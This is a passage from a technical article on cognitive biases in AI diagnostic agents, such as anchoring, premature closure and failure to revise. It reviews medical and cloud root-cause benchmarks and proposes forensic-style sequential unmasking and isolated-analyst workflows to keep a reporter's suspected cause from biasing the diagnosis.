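In the last round, several models requested only one or two items before answering. They did not examine genetic results or data on the response to treatment, which doctors need to identify a cancer's subtype and choose a treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% for diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment combined.

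Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that extra requests would have improved a particular model's answers, because a stronger model may both request more information and reason better. About 41% of the models' requests did not produce a result, because they were invalid, were for something not yet available or needed redirecting to a similar item.

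The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify errors in 1,008 reasoning traces from the 17 models that provided full traces. It looked for five cognitive biases: anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure, availability bias (overrating diagnoses that come easily to mind) and search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation). It also looked for invented findings, contradictions and excessively long lists of diagnoses. The researchers left out incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses because they measured these in other ways.

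Claude found 93 errors in 89 traces, which were 8.8% of all traces. The most common errors were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. If that is their order of frequency, anchoring accounted for at most 31 errors and appeared in no more than about 3% of traces. The paper calls anchoring the most frequent cognitive bias, which makes sense only if search satisficing and premature closure count as process errors, but its methods section lists them as biases. These figures also depend on what the models wrote down and on the judgement of Claude, which was one of the models tested.

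Braitsch and colleagues see stronger signs of anchoring in how the diagnoses changed between rounds. Of 323 diagnoses wrong or incomplete in the first round, 212 (65.6%) remained so in the last. But the required answer became more specific as the case progressed. In one case it changed from a bone marrow disorder to a particular form of acute leukaemia with a risk category. Models that correctly changed their diagnosis to leukaemia still lost marks for leaving out details, even though they had not clung to an early diagnosis.

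The low number of requests shows that the search was incomplete, not that it was biased. Suppose an agent investigating the payments fault normally makes ten queries: four about the database, four about the connection pool and two about the network. If the engineer's suspicion makes it stop after two, two and one, its search is less complete but does not favour the upgrade. If it still makes ten queries but nine are about the database, the suspicion has changed where it looks. Even this could be reasonable if those nine queries could rule out the upgrade.

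Braitsch and colleagues measured how much information the models obtained but did not compare the same case with and without a suggested diagnosis, so their results can't show whether a favoured diagnosis influenced which tests the models requested. The remedy depends on whether an agent stops too soon or searches in a biased way. Requiring five more queries might lead the first kind of agent to the leak, but the second might use all five on the database.

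## Agents that settle too early and do not revise

An agent can settle on the wrong cause even when nobody has suggested a cause to it. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before testing the plausible alternatives, and failure to revise means keeping a claim after evidence contradicts it. In the payments case, an agent closes prematurely if it finds two slow queries and reports the upgrade as the cause without opening the connection pool's statistics. It fails to revise if it opens the statistics, finds most of the borrowed connections idle, and still reports the upgrade as the cause.

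Stopping early isn't always a mistake, because tests take time. Let p be the probability of the leading cause, c the cost of a test that would confirm it or rule it out, and W the cost of acting on the wrong cause. The test is worth running when:

c < (1 − p) · W

Given the engineer's guess and the logs, the leak had a probability of 0.71. If withdrawing the release takes an hour, doing so immediately would waste about 17 minutes on average (0.29 × 60). The team should first spend two minutes checking the age of the borrowed connections. An agent that skips this check has stopped too early, even if the leak turns out to be the cause.

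### How a first guess affects later steps

Suppose the ticket lists only symptoms and alerts, with no suspected cause, and the first alert concerns the database's processor. The agent writes that the database may be overloaded and checks the slow query log. It finds two slow queries, writes that they support its guess, and checks the database's memory next. The guess stays in the agent's context and can direct its later checks as an engineer's suspicion would. After ten rounds, the context may contain eight results about the database and none about the pool.

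The agent can also become more confident each time it rereads the guess. Suppose it starts with even odds between an overload and a leak, and its queries favour neither. If rereading its guess multiplies the odds of an overload by 1.5 each round, the probability reaches 88% after five rounds.

### Six open models on two cloud systems

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses over 228 days of computing time. They simplified the task to isolate the models' reasoning, using a program to extract alerts from the logs, metrics and call traces beforehand and limiting each case to one fault. The cases came from two test systems, MicroSS (152 faults, 24 components) and Online Boutique, a demonstration shop (148 faults, 60 components).

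The researchers compared the straight-shot workflow with two kinds of agent, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute, the second of which planned first. All of them received the alerts. The straight-shot model also received a full map of the system, while the agents used tools to look up components and their connections. Every run had to end with three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path the fault took as it spread.

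The table shows the percentage of runs in which at least one of the three hypotheses named both the right component and the right fault type. DeepSeek-R1 appears only in the straight-shot workflow because this version could not call tools.

| Model | MicroSS: straight-shot | MicroSS: ReAct | MicroSS: Plan-and-Execute | Boutique: straight-shot | Boutique: ReAct | Boutique: Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
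| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 34 | 29 | 3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 36 | 35 | 30 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29 | 31 | 29 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B, distilled) | 33 | – | – | 2.5 | – | – |
| Command R+ (104B) | 27 | 26 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Working as an agent rarely helped these models and sometimes hurt their performance badly, partly because many runs ended in an execution error, such as reaching the step limit. Under Plan-and-Execute, this happened in 87.3% of runs by the smaller Qwen model and 77.3% of runs by Llama 3.2. The straight-shot models were also given the whole map, whereas an agent that made few lookups had to guess at connections it hadn't seen.

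### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell and colleagues read samples of the output to find out how the reasoning went wrong, and drew up a list of 16 types of failure, which they refined over seven rounds. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 reasoning traces with every failure it found. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these traces and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

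The researchers use the label "anchoring bias" for a failure close to premature closure. The judge applied it when an agent considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. It could also apply when an agent planned to examine three services but looked up only one. "Failure to update belief" is a separate label. In the researchers' example, an agent blames a cache for discarding data, a later lookup shows that the cache is working normally, and the final answer still blames the cache.

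The most common failures were invented evidence and evidence too weak for the claim, rather than anchoring or failure to update, according to the project's web page, the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*. The judge found anchoring more often in Llama 3.2 and Command R+, particularly in traces with many steps, than in the Qwen models. Failure to update varied widely between models and workflows. Traces contained an average of 5.1 kinds of failure under ReAct, 4.8 under Plan-and-Execute and 4.6 in the straight-shot workflow.

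The researchers measured how each failure was related to accuracy. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses among traces with the failure, and p₀ the share among traces without it. Then:

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

Anchoring and failure to update were among the four failures most strongly associated with wrong diagnoses, along with repetition without progress and arbitrary selection of evidence. For each of the four, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower when the failure was present, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. These figures come from the risk difference and the relative risk. If, for example, 40% of traces without anchoring were correct and 20% of those with it were, the risk difference would be −20 percentage points and the relative risk would be 0.5.

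These associations don't show that anchoring caused the errors. A hard fault may make an agent more likely both to fix on one idea and to get the answer wrong, and a weak model may do both more often than a strong one. Two other failures, one of which was evidence too weak for the claim, were associated with a higher rate of correct diagnoses. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any was badly supported.

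The judge was also given the true cause. It was told not to mark a failure merely because the diagnosis was wrong, but it had to decide which alternatives were "reasonable", and having the answer could affect that decision. Telling a fingerprint examiner that the suspect has confessed creates the same problem. Running the judge again on the same traces without the answer would show how much the answer affected its judgments.

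A causal test would pause an agent after its first guess and continue the run many times from that point, half the time with the guess deleted and the query results left in place. If the final diagnoses differed between the two sets of runs, the guess would be responsible. Riddell and colleagues did not run this test. The models they tested are also small or old by current standards, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of what the best models can now do.

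### Results without logs, metrics or call traces

Riddell and colleagues also repeated the diagnoses with one kind of alert removed. Removing metrics made nearly all the models worse at locating the fault, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Removing logs mainly made them worse at naming the type of fault, by up to 13 points. But removing call traces often improved the results, raising the share of complete hypotheses that were correct by up to 6 or 7 points and the share of valid fault paths by up to 28 points.

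The 28-point gain in valid paths is less impressive than it sounds, because a path counted as valid if every link in it existed on the map of the system, even if the fault had not travelled along it. The gain in correct hypotheses is better evidence that call traces distracted the models. A perfect Bayesian reasoner could not do worse on average with more evidence, because it could give useless evidence no weight.

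The researchers noticed that models with call traces focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy enough to hide rarer signals. In the payments case, an agent might follow hundreds of slow calls from the payments service to the database and miss a single alert about the connection pool. Call traces are still worth keeping, because some faults may be impossible to locate without them.

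### Evidence that agents found and did not use

Lu and colleagues gave newer models access to the stored logs, metrics and call traces instead of prepared alerts. They analysed 5,000 runs on 500 faults in a train-booking system. They ran nine agent programs with Qwen3.5-Plus and ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each fault, they worked out the path from the faulty service to the symptom and checked it by hand.

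With Qwen3.5-Plus, the agents located between 42.6% and 79.6% of the faults. The best three were general-purpose agents that kept querying as results arrived. All five agents designed for root-cause analysis did worse, including one that Lu and colleagues say committed to an answer as soon as it could produce one. That agent averaged 6.4 rounds and located 46.6% of the faults, while ThinkDepth.ai averaged 44.7 rounds and located 79.2%. Switching ThinkDepth.ai to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy to 90.0% and reduced the number of rounds.

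In each program with comparable round counts, unsuccessful runs were longer on average than successful ones. With ThinkDepth.ai and Qwen3.5-Plus, unsuccessful runs averaged 50.7 rounds and successful runs 43.1. Hard faults probably take longer, but the result also shows that an agent can fail without stopping early. It may settle on a cause early and spend the remaining rounds looking in the wrong place.

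In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but never inspected its metrics. It went back to check the symptom and reported the affected service as the cause. Lu and colleagues measured how often agents followed up evidence by checking whether each round's queries concerned services on the fault's path that had appeared in the previous result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed up at least some of this evidence in 54.3% of rounds and Qwen3.5-Plus in 24.9%. With both models, agents followed up more evidence in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones. The measure covers only the next round, so it misses evidence that an agent used later.

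The researchers then classified the errors in all 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service. The table covers nine types of error and shows the percentage of each model's failed runs that contained each type. A run could contain several types.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant, for example by confusing caller and callee | 86.0 | 61.5 |
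| Named a causal state outside the permitted list | 82.0 | 20.2 |
| Did not test the claimed link between two services | 54.0 | 68.3 |
| Trusted the most conspicuous anomaly | 42.0 | 32.7 |
| Did not check the resources or running state of specific components | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0 | 44.2 |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0 | 34.6 |
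| Did not compare with a healthy period | 26.0 | 51.9 |
| Abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result | 0 | 12.5 |

The seventh error in Lu and colleagues' list, "anchor lock", corresponds to failure to revise. It occurred in 14 failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 with Qwen3.5-Plus, or 2.8% and 7.2% of each model's 500 runs. These figures exclude any successful runs in which the agent held on to a mistaken idea for a while. The Claude rate is close to the rate of anchoring that Braitsch and colleagues found in medical agents, at most about 3% of traces. Failure to revise therefore seems to cause a minority of wrong diagnoses in these models, and misread and missing evidence were more common.

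Both models date from February 2026, and newer ones may make different errors, just as these two differed from each other. Failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 involved misreading the evidence more often, and failing to collect it less often, than failed runs with Qwen3.5-Plus.

### A genuine error from the wrong port

An agent can also create misleading evidence with its own queries. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that test a connection on the wrong port (the number that identifies a program on a machine). The test fails, and the agent may treat the failure as a symptom of the incident.

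Suppose the payments database accepts connections on port 5432. An agent that has already written "the database may be down" tests port 3306, the usual port for a different database product. The connection fails because nothing is listening there, but the agent records that the database is unreachable and concludes that the upgrade broke it. A reader who checks this diagnosis against the trace will find a real error message that seems to support it.

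The agent overestimates what the test result can show. A test on port 3306 would fail whether the cause was a bad upgrade, a connection leak or a network fault, so the result should not change their probabilities. The agent could have discovered this by repeating the test on another day or looking up which port the payments service uses. If it does neither, the false symptom stays in its context and influences every later step.

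Wang and colleagues give the wrong port as a general example and do not report how often it happened. They chose which failed runs to read so as to cover many kinds of fault, not to estimate frequencies. In the same runs, they found agents that inspected one abnormal service and settled on it without checking other explanations. Other agents confirmed that a service's connections were normal but did not take the next step of checking how its traffic was routed.

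### Correct diagnoses with missing evidence

Premature closure can also go unnoticed when an agent's answer is correct. Cloud-OpsBench contains 754 faults in two test systems, Online Boutique and TrainTicket. Wang and colleagues recorded what each diagnostic tool returned during a fault and replayed these recordings, so that all the agents investigated the same incident. For each fault, they listed the facts an agent needed to establish and the queries that could establish them.

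GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on both Online Boutique and TrainTicket. In 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, its diagnosis was correct but its evidence was incomplete. In one example from the benchmark, an agent saw a service's response time rise from 2 milliseconds to about 4,000 and correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code, but it never opened the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause.

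The researchers had to judge which evidence to require, so they read 100 correct but incomplete investigations by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing log entry or event without checking the setting or component behind it. In 22, the evidence could not distinguish between rival causes, and the agent guessed. In the other five, the agent found the cause by a valid route that the researchers hadn't listed.

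The 22 guesses are clear cases of premature closure. The 73 are less clear, because an unmistakable log entry can justify a diagnosis on its own. An engineer repairing the fault would still need to know which setting is wrong.

Lu and colleagues found a similar gap between naming the faulty service and working out how the fault spread. They asked agents to name the fault's source and draw its path, then gave the links between services an F1 score, which is 1 if the agent drew exactly the true links and 0 if it drew none of them. Even among runs that located the fault, no program averaged above 0.67. In the same program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 located 10.8 percentage points more faults than Qwen3.5-Plus, but on correctly located faults, Sonnet's links scored 0.67 and Qwen's scored 0.66.

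Having an agent review its own diagnosis did little to make its evidence more complete. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of organising an investigation, all using GLM-5.1. One version checked its proposed diagnosis against the evidence and could then investigate further. It was correct in 84% of cases on Online Boutique, compared with 81% for plain ReAct, but both collected complete evidence in 68% of cases. Running the model inside Codex, a program designed for coding agents, raised complete evidence to 83% and accuracy to 86%, but used about 60% more tool calls and more than twice as many tokens.

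### Checks built from earlier failures

Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to design DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that they added to existing agents. One part, the Grounder, gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, so that it knows what it could examine. The other, the Verifier, has the agent review a list of common omissions and misreadings before it starts. When the agent drafts a diagnosis, the Verifier prompts it to reconcile the draft with the evidence it has collected.

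In one incident, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. The agent without DiagGuard blamed an advertising service that was always noisy, and never looked at the storage machines. When the agent used DiagGuard, it went on to check those machines and found the fault.

The researchers tested DiagGuard with two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, on two sets of incidents that they had not used to compile the list. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent program, model and incident set, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both came from a set of only 57 incidents, where they amount to two and 20 more correct diagnoses. The program with the largest gain had located just two of the 57 faults without DiagGuard. On the other set, which has 400 incidents, ThinkDepth.ai gained 6.5 points with Qwen3.5-Plus and 9.0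 with Doubao.

To separate the effects of the two parts, the researchers ran ThinkDepth.ai with Doubao five times on each of the 400 incidents.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Correct in at least one of five runs (%) | Tokens per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DiagGuard | 43.5 | 62.3 | 177,000 |
| Verifier only | 47.6 | 65.8 | 344,000 |
| Grounder only | 48.0 | 67.3 | 212,000 |
| Both | 52.5 | 73.0 | 319,000 |

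Each part helped by about the same amount, and their combined gain was roughly the sum of their separate gains. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the version with only the Verifier used the most tokens and gained the least. The middle column shows how much the outcome varied between runs. Without DiagGuard, the agent was right 43.5% of the time on average but found the cause at least once in 62.3% of incidents, so for many incidents it could reach either a right or a wrong answer from the same starting information. An unlucky first guess could produce this pattern, but so could random variation at any later step.

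On the 57 incidents, DiagGuard reduced the average number of different errors per run from 1.94 to 1.39. The two largest reductions were in errors of collecting evidence. The share of runs with an untested link between services fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, and the share that abandoned a source of evidence fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. Misreading the data did not become less common (11.8% before and 13.6% after), so an agent with DiagGuard may run the right query and still draw the wrong conclusion.

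## Separating what was observed from what was suspected

DiagGuard gives an agent more checks to make, but if the ticket names a suspected cause, the agent reads it before making any of them. A team can also control when the agent learns of the suspicion, or which agent learns of it. Forensic scientists developed procedures for controlling when and by whom information is seen, because some information is necessary even though it can bias an examiner. A laboratory can withhold a confession, which isn't task-relevant, but a fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print.

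### Linear sequential unmasking

In *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter about DNA evidence, a group of scientists and lawyers proposed that examiners interpret and document the crime-scene sample before they see the suspect's. Examiners could later change that first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a change makes a possible bias visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes:

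1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone and records what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident each of these judgements is.
3. The laboratory releases the suspect's sample, as late as possible and only when the examiner needs it.
4. The examiner compares the two and documents any change to the first analysis, within limits that the laboratory has set in advance.

The limit could be a maximum number of changes, or a rule that examiners may add details but not delete them. It could also depend on confidence, so that an examiner could revise a doubtful detail fairly easily but would need a colleague's blind review to change one recorded as certain, if the laboratory allowed that change at all. If many details are doubtful, several examiners could read the evidence independently and reach a consensus before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

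The procedure is called "linear" because the reasoning goes from the evidence to the suspect and not back. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because of the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

A diagnosis agent could follow the same steps in the payments case. It would first read the symptoms, logs and metrics without the engineer's suspicion and record a probability for each cause: 0.05 for the upgrade, 0.79 for the leak and 0.16 for the network. The team would then release her suspicion, and the agent would record its new probabilities and its reasons for changing them. The two records show how much weight it gave her:

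weight of the suspicion = odds of the upgrade afterwards ÷ odds of the upgrade before

Her hit rate justifies a weight of 3, which raises the upgrade's probability of being the cause to 0.14. An agent that raises it to 0.5 has moved the odds from 1 to 18 to even, which takes a weight of 18. If the agent had read her suspicion at the start, it would have produced only the final figure, and the team couldn't have told how much of it came from the logs.

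The recorded judgement stays in the agent's context and may anchor its later reasoning. An agent that has misread the logs and settled on the leak might then resist a correct suspicion, and strict limits on revising the judgement would make this worse. Dror and colleagues recognise that the suspect's sample can alert examiners to something they overlooked, so they seek a balance between forbidding changes and allowing unlimited ones.

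### Choosing the order of release

Linear sequential unmasking was designed for comparing two samples, such as fingerprints or handwriting. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended it to all forensic decisions, because people can reach different decisions when the same information arrives in a different order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a forensic pathologist, for example, may have no suspect's sample to compare but should still begin by examining the body.

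The expanded version ranks information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly the information might push an examiner towards one conclusion. Objectivity is high when the information has few possible interpretations. Relevance is how essential the information is to the task. Examiners should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the criteria into a worksheet. The examiner, or someone who screens incoming cases, rates each item from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. High ratings mean the examiner should see the item late or never. The worksheet also has space for the reasons behind each rating and a plan for limiting the item's influence. The ratings below are suggestions from the paper, and the last column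 adds rough equivalents from the payments case.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Logs and metrics |
| Ranked results of a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 | A monitoring tool's ranking of suspicious services |
| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 | The note about March's upgrade |
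| Another examiner's decision on the same evidence | 4 | 3 | 5 | The night shift's entry |
| A suggestion of what the conclusion should be | 4 | 4 | 5 | The engineer's suspicion |

An item can be both biasing and essential, so the ratings alone don't determine an order. The suspect's sample gets 4 for biasing power but 1 for irrelevance, so the examiner needs it early despite the risk. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could withhold anything rated above a fixed limit, but they don't say what the limit should be.

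They also apply the worksheet to the Mayfield case. A colleague would run the computer search and shuffle the 20 candidates so that the examiner wouldn't know which one the program had ranked highest. After recording a conclusion, the examiner would see the rankings and have to justify any change. An incident team could similarly give the agent a monitoring tool's list of suspicious services in random order and withhold the scores until the agent has examined the services.

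The irrelevance ratings don't apply directly to fault diagnosis. A colleague's decision is rated 5 for irrelevance because a second examiner is supposed to provide an independent check, but an agent that has to name the cause should eventually consider the engineer's suspicion.

### Evidence that the procedure works

Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that a growing number of forensic laboratories use linear sequential unmasking, but few have published accounts of how they do it. The method adds work, since somebody has to screen each case file and decide when to release each item. Osborne and Taylor (2018) report in *Contextual information management* that a New Zealand agency tested a simpler way of withholding information on ten cases of bloodstain analysis. A second examiner checked each interpretation without seeing the case information or the first examiner's notes. Staff widely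 agreed that this had little effect on the number of people needed, the cost or the time. The trial is evidence that blind checking takes few extra resources, but not that it makes conclusions more accurate.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested the effect of the order of information with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. The participants read about a fictitious man convicted of raping a colleague, then scored his risk of reoffending on a standard scale based on age and criminal record. The correct score put his risk below average. Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as a lack of empathy with the victim, which made him seem dangerous. The researchers told everyone what the correct score meant, then asked whether they would rate his risk the same, higher or lower.

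Among participants who never saw the extra details, 48% departed from the score, compared with 76% of those who read the details at the start and 72% of those who read them only after using the scale. Almost all of the departures were upward. The data were 7.55 times as likely if sequencing had no effect as if it reduced the bias. Excluding people who had used the scale incorrectly lowered this ratio to 2.75, so the evidence against a benefit is moderate at best.

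Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop the expanded procedure and its worksheet, criticised the experiment, partly because the procedure requires laboratories to exclude irrelevant information, not just delay it. Oberlader and Verschuere report this objection in their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), and answer that a forensic psychologist often has no clear rule for what is irrelevant and has to consider the whole file. They agree that the experiment tested only one element of the procedure and left out others, such as documenting changes.

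Another objection is that participants received feedback on the correct score, which real assessors don't. Sequencing might help by keeping assessors from seeing details that could lead them to score the scale wrongly, but that couldn't improve the final judgement here because everyone learned the correct score first. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people give less weight to a vivid detail when they read it later, and it found no sign that they do.

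If models behave the same way, revealing the engineer's suspicion late would protect an agent's reading of the logs but not its final diagnosis. To protect the diagnosis as well, at least one agent would have to finish without seeing the suspicion. This would not remove an agent's existing biases. Nearly half of the participants who saw no extra details departed from the score, probably because people tend to overestimate how often sexual offenders reoffend. Training may similarly bias a model toward attributing timeouts to upgrades.

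Shielding can also discard useful information. The Open University's *CSI* argues that context doesn't necessarily lead to wrong decisions, partly because fingerprints from a crime scene are more likely than not to match the suspect's. It also notes that some studies of bias had very small samples, no control group or no measure of accuracy. A diagnosis system has no jury to consider the withheld context, so its designers have to decide where else the system should consider a suspicion they remove from the evidence.

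### A separate analyst for the reporter's theory

The workflow that Seegers and colleagues built for Volvo's driverless mining trucks sends the reporter's theory to only one analyst. They had started with a single agent, which adopted causes that reporters suggested, settled too quickly on the first plausible explanation, and did poorly when the ticket gave the wrong time.

The new workflow starts with an intake step, in which a language model rewrites the ticket as a neutral description of the symptoms. If the ticket contains a suspected cause, the model removes it and stores it separately as a "seed hypothesis". The next step searches the truck's recording for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, to correct the reported time.

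Ordinary programs then select unusual signals and events from the gigabytes of data in the recording. A model condenses these into a report on the state of each subsystem and a timeline called the event chain. Doing this once for all the analysts more than halved the median cost of an investigation compared with an earlier version, in which each analyst searched the recording itself.

Up to five analysts work in parallel. Each is a language model in its own session, so none can see what the others have read or written.

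| Analyst | Method | Receives the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | Builds a timeline and a fault tree, which branches from the symptom down to conditions that could produce it | No |
| Creative | Asks "why" repeatedly and compares where the fault occurred with where it could have occurred but did not | No |
| Code | Follows messages and function calls through the program | No |
| Regression | Looks for recent code changes that could have introduced the fault | No |
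| Seed evaluator | Searches for evidence for and against the reporter's theory | Yes |

All the analysts receive the neutral description, the subsystem report and the event chain, and they can query the logs and code. They submit their hypotheses on a standard form that requires evidence against each one or a statement that they found none. The seed evaluator runs only if the ticket contained a theory, and its hypothesis gets no special status.

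A coordinating agent merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism. Another model, which wrote none of them, rates each merged hypothesis on five criteria, including how much it explains and whether it fits the timing. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts who reached the hypothesis, so agreement raises its rank.

Forensic examiners receive biasing information late because they can't forget it once they've seen it. A team using language models can easily open a fresh session for each analyst, so some analysts can work without the theory while another tests it.

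### Results on 12 incidents

Seegers and colleagues tested the workflow on 12 past incidents with known fixes, restoring the code to its state just before each fix. They compared it with a single agent that received the whole ticket, including any theory. Both used Claude Sonnet 5 and the same data tools, and each returned three ranked hypotheses with the code locations involved. The table shows in how many incidents a hypothesis named the right part of the code. A module is a large part of the program that contains files, which contain functions.

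| | Workflow: top three | Single agent: top three | Workflow: first choice | Single agent: first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right module | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Right file | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Right function | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the workflow and $0.94 for the single agent. Isolating the theory accounts for little of the difference, because it requires only one extra analyst on tickets that contain a theory.

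The workflow's two-incident advantage could easily be due to chance. Its top three hypotheses included the right file in three incidents where the single agent's did not, and the reverse happened in one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the workflow would occur 31% of the time. The single agent's second choice was right more often than its first, so some of the workflow's advantage in first choices came from better ranking.

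A system can find the right file and still explain the fault incorrectly. Two engineers from the team that maintains the driving software compared the workflow's hypotheses with the known fixes. They accepted a hypothesis if it identified the defect well enough for an engineer to make the repair in the right place. One engineer accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine incidents, the other in four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected, so they seem to have applied different thresholds. In three incidents, the workflow pointed to a file or module that the fix had changed, but both engineers rejected its explanations. The engineers did not rate the single agent's hypotheses, so the experiment can't show which system explained the faults better.

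The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the theory. The workflow had several analysts, different methods, a form that required contrary evidence and about nine times the budget, and any of these could have helped. A direct test would run the same workflow three times on each ticket, once with the theory in the shared description, once with it deleted and once with it given to one analyst. Only six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, so the test would need many more incidents. Running the single agent several times and merging its answers would show how much the larger budget contributed.

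### Three incidents

In incident C02, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop. In some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded the limit and blamed a lack of hysteresis in the speed control. Hysteresis means using different thresholds for switching something on and off, so that small changes around one threshold don't switch it back and forth.

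The software did lack hysteresis, but in a different component. The truck searches for terrain it can't drive on only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge. The single agent attributed the incident to speed control in all three of its hypotheses and didn't identify the right code in any of them.

The workflow's neutral description included the excess speed but not the reporter's explanation for it. Only the structured analyst traced the speed to the interrupted search. The seed evaluator found that the evidence weakened the reporter's theory. Both engineers accepted the structured analyst's hypothesis, although the workflow had ranked it third.

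In C07, engineers tested rollover protection by tilting a trailer on a ramp with its dump body raised until an angle warning stopped the mission. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping its load at the same dangerous tilt. The reporter suspected the fixed unloading spot used in the test.

The seed evaluator refuted this theory and, while examining the restart, found the real defect. Restarting the task creates a new angle monitor that reports a safe angle until a short timer runs out, and the truck can finish dumping before then. Three analysts who had not seen the theory found the same defect, so the workflow would probably have found it anyway. The single agent named the right function but left the restart out of its explanation.

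In C09, only the seed evaluator produced the hypothesis that both engineers gave the highest score.

| Incident | Single agent, which read the theory | Analysts who did not read it | Seed evaluator, which read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C02 | Followed the theory to the wrong code | One found the defect | Found evidence that weakened the theory |
| C07 | Named the right function but not the role of the restart | Three found the defect | Refuted the theory and found the defect |
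| C09 | Named the right file | None reached the accepted explanation | Found the defect |

Giving each theory to only one analyst preserved the best explanation in C09, which the workflow would have lost by deleting every theory. It also hid the reporter's theory in C02 from the structured analyst, which might otherwise have followed it, as the single agent did. C02 is the only clear case in which a theory misled the single agent, so we can't tell from these 12 incidents how often isolating theories is worth the extra work.

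### Limits of a neutral rewrite

The workflow depends on a model to separate observations from conjectures, and the model can mistakenly remove an observation or keep a conjecture. If it had removed the excess speed from the C02 ticket along with the theory, the structured analyst would have lost the clue that led to the defect. Seegers and colleagues also warn that a theory phrased as an observation could pass into the shared description unchanged. The table shows how an intake step might handle four statements in a ticket about the payments fault.

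| In the ticket | Shared description | Kept for one analyst |
|---|---|---|
| "Payments have been timing out since 9:10" | The same statement | Nothing |
| "Upgrade-related timeouts" | "Timeouts" | The upgrade caused the timeouts |
| "The database is slow again" | "The reporter saw requests waiting", if she can confirm this | The database is slow |
| "We upgraded the database last night" | The upgrade, listed with all other recent changes | The upgrade is the likely cause |

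An engineer who reports that "the database is slow again" may have seen only that requests were waiting. A model can't tell from the sentence alone whether she observed the slowness or inferred it. It would have to check the database's response times or ask her what she saw.

The upgrade is a fact, so the description should keep it. But if the description includes no other changes, every analyst will probably consider the upgrade first, and the description will have suggested the engineer's theory without stating it. The intake step could avoid this by copying every recent change from the deployment records, including the release from three days ago. It should also keep the original ticket for the engineers, in case the rewrite introduces errors.

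A neutral description doesn't help if the accompanying evidence is incomplete. The event chain contains departures from expected behaviour, so it can omit a missing message or a value that stayed within its normal range. This could make a slow connection leak hard to see. The number of free connections might look normal for three days, and an event chain that began shortly before the first timeout would not include the release that started the leak. The analysts could still query older logs, but nothing in their shared evidence would give them a reason to.

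### When only one analyst is right

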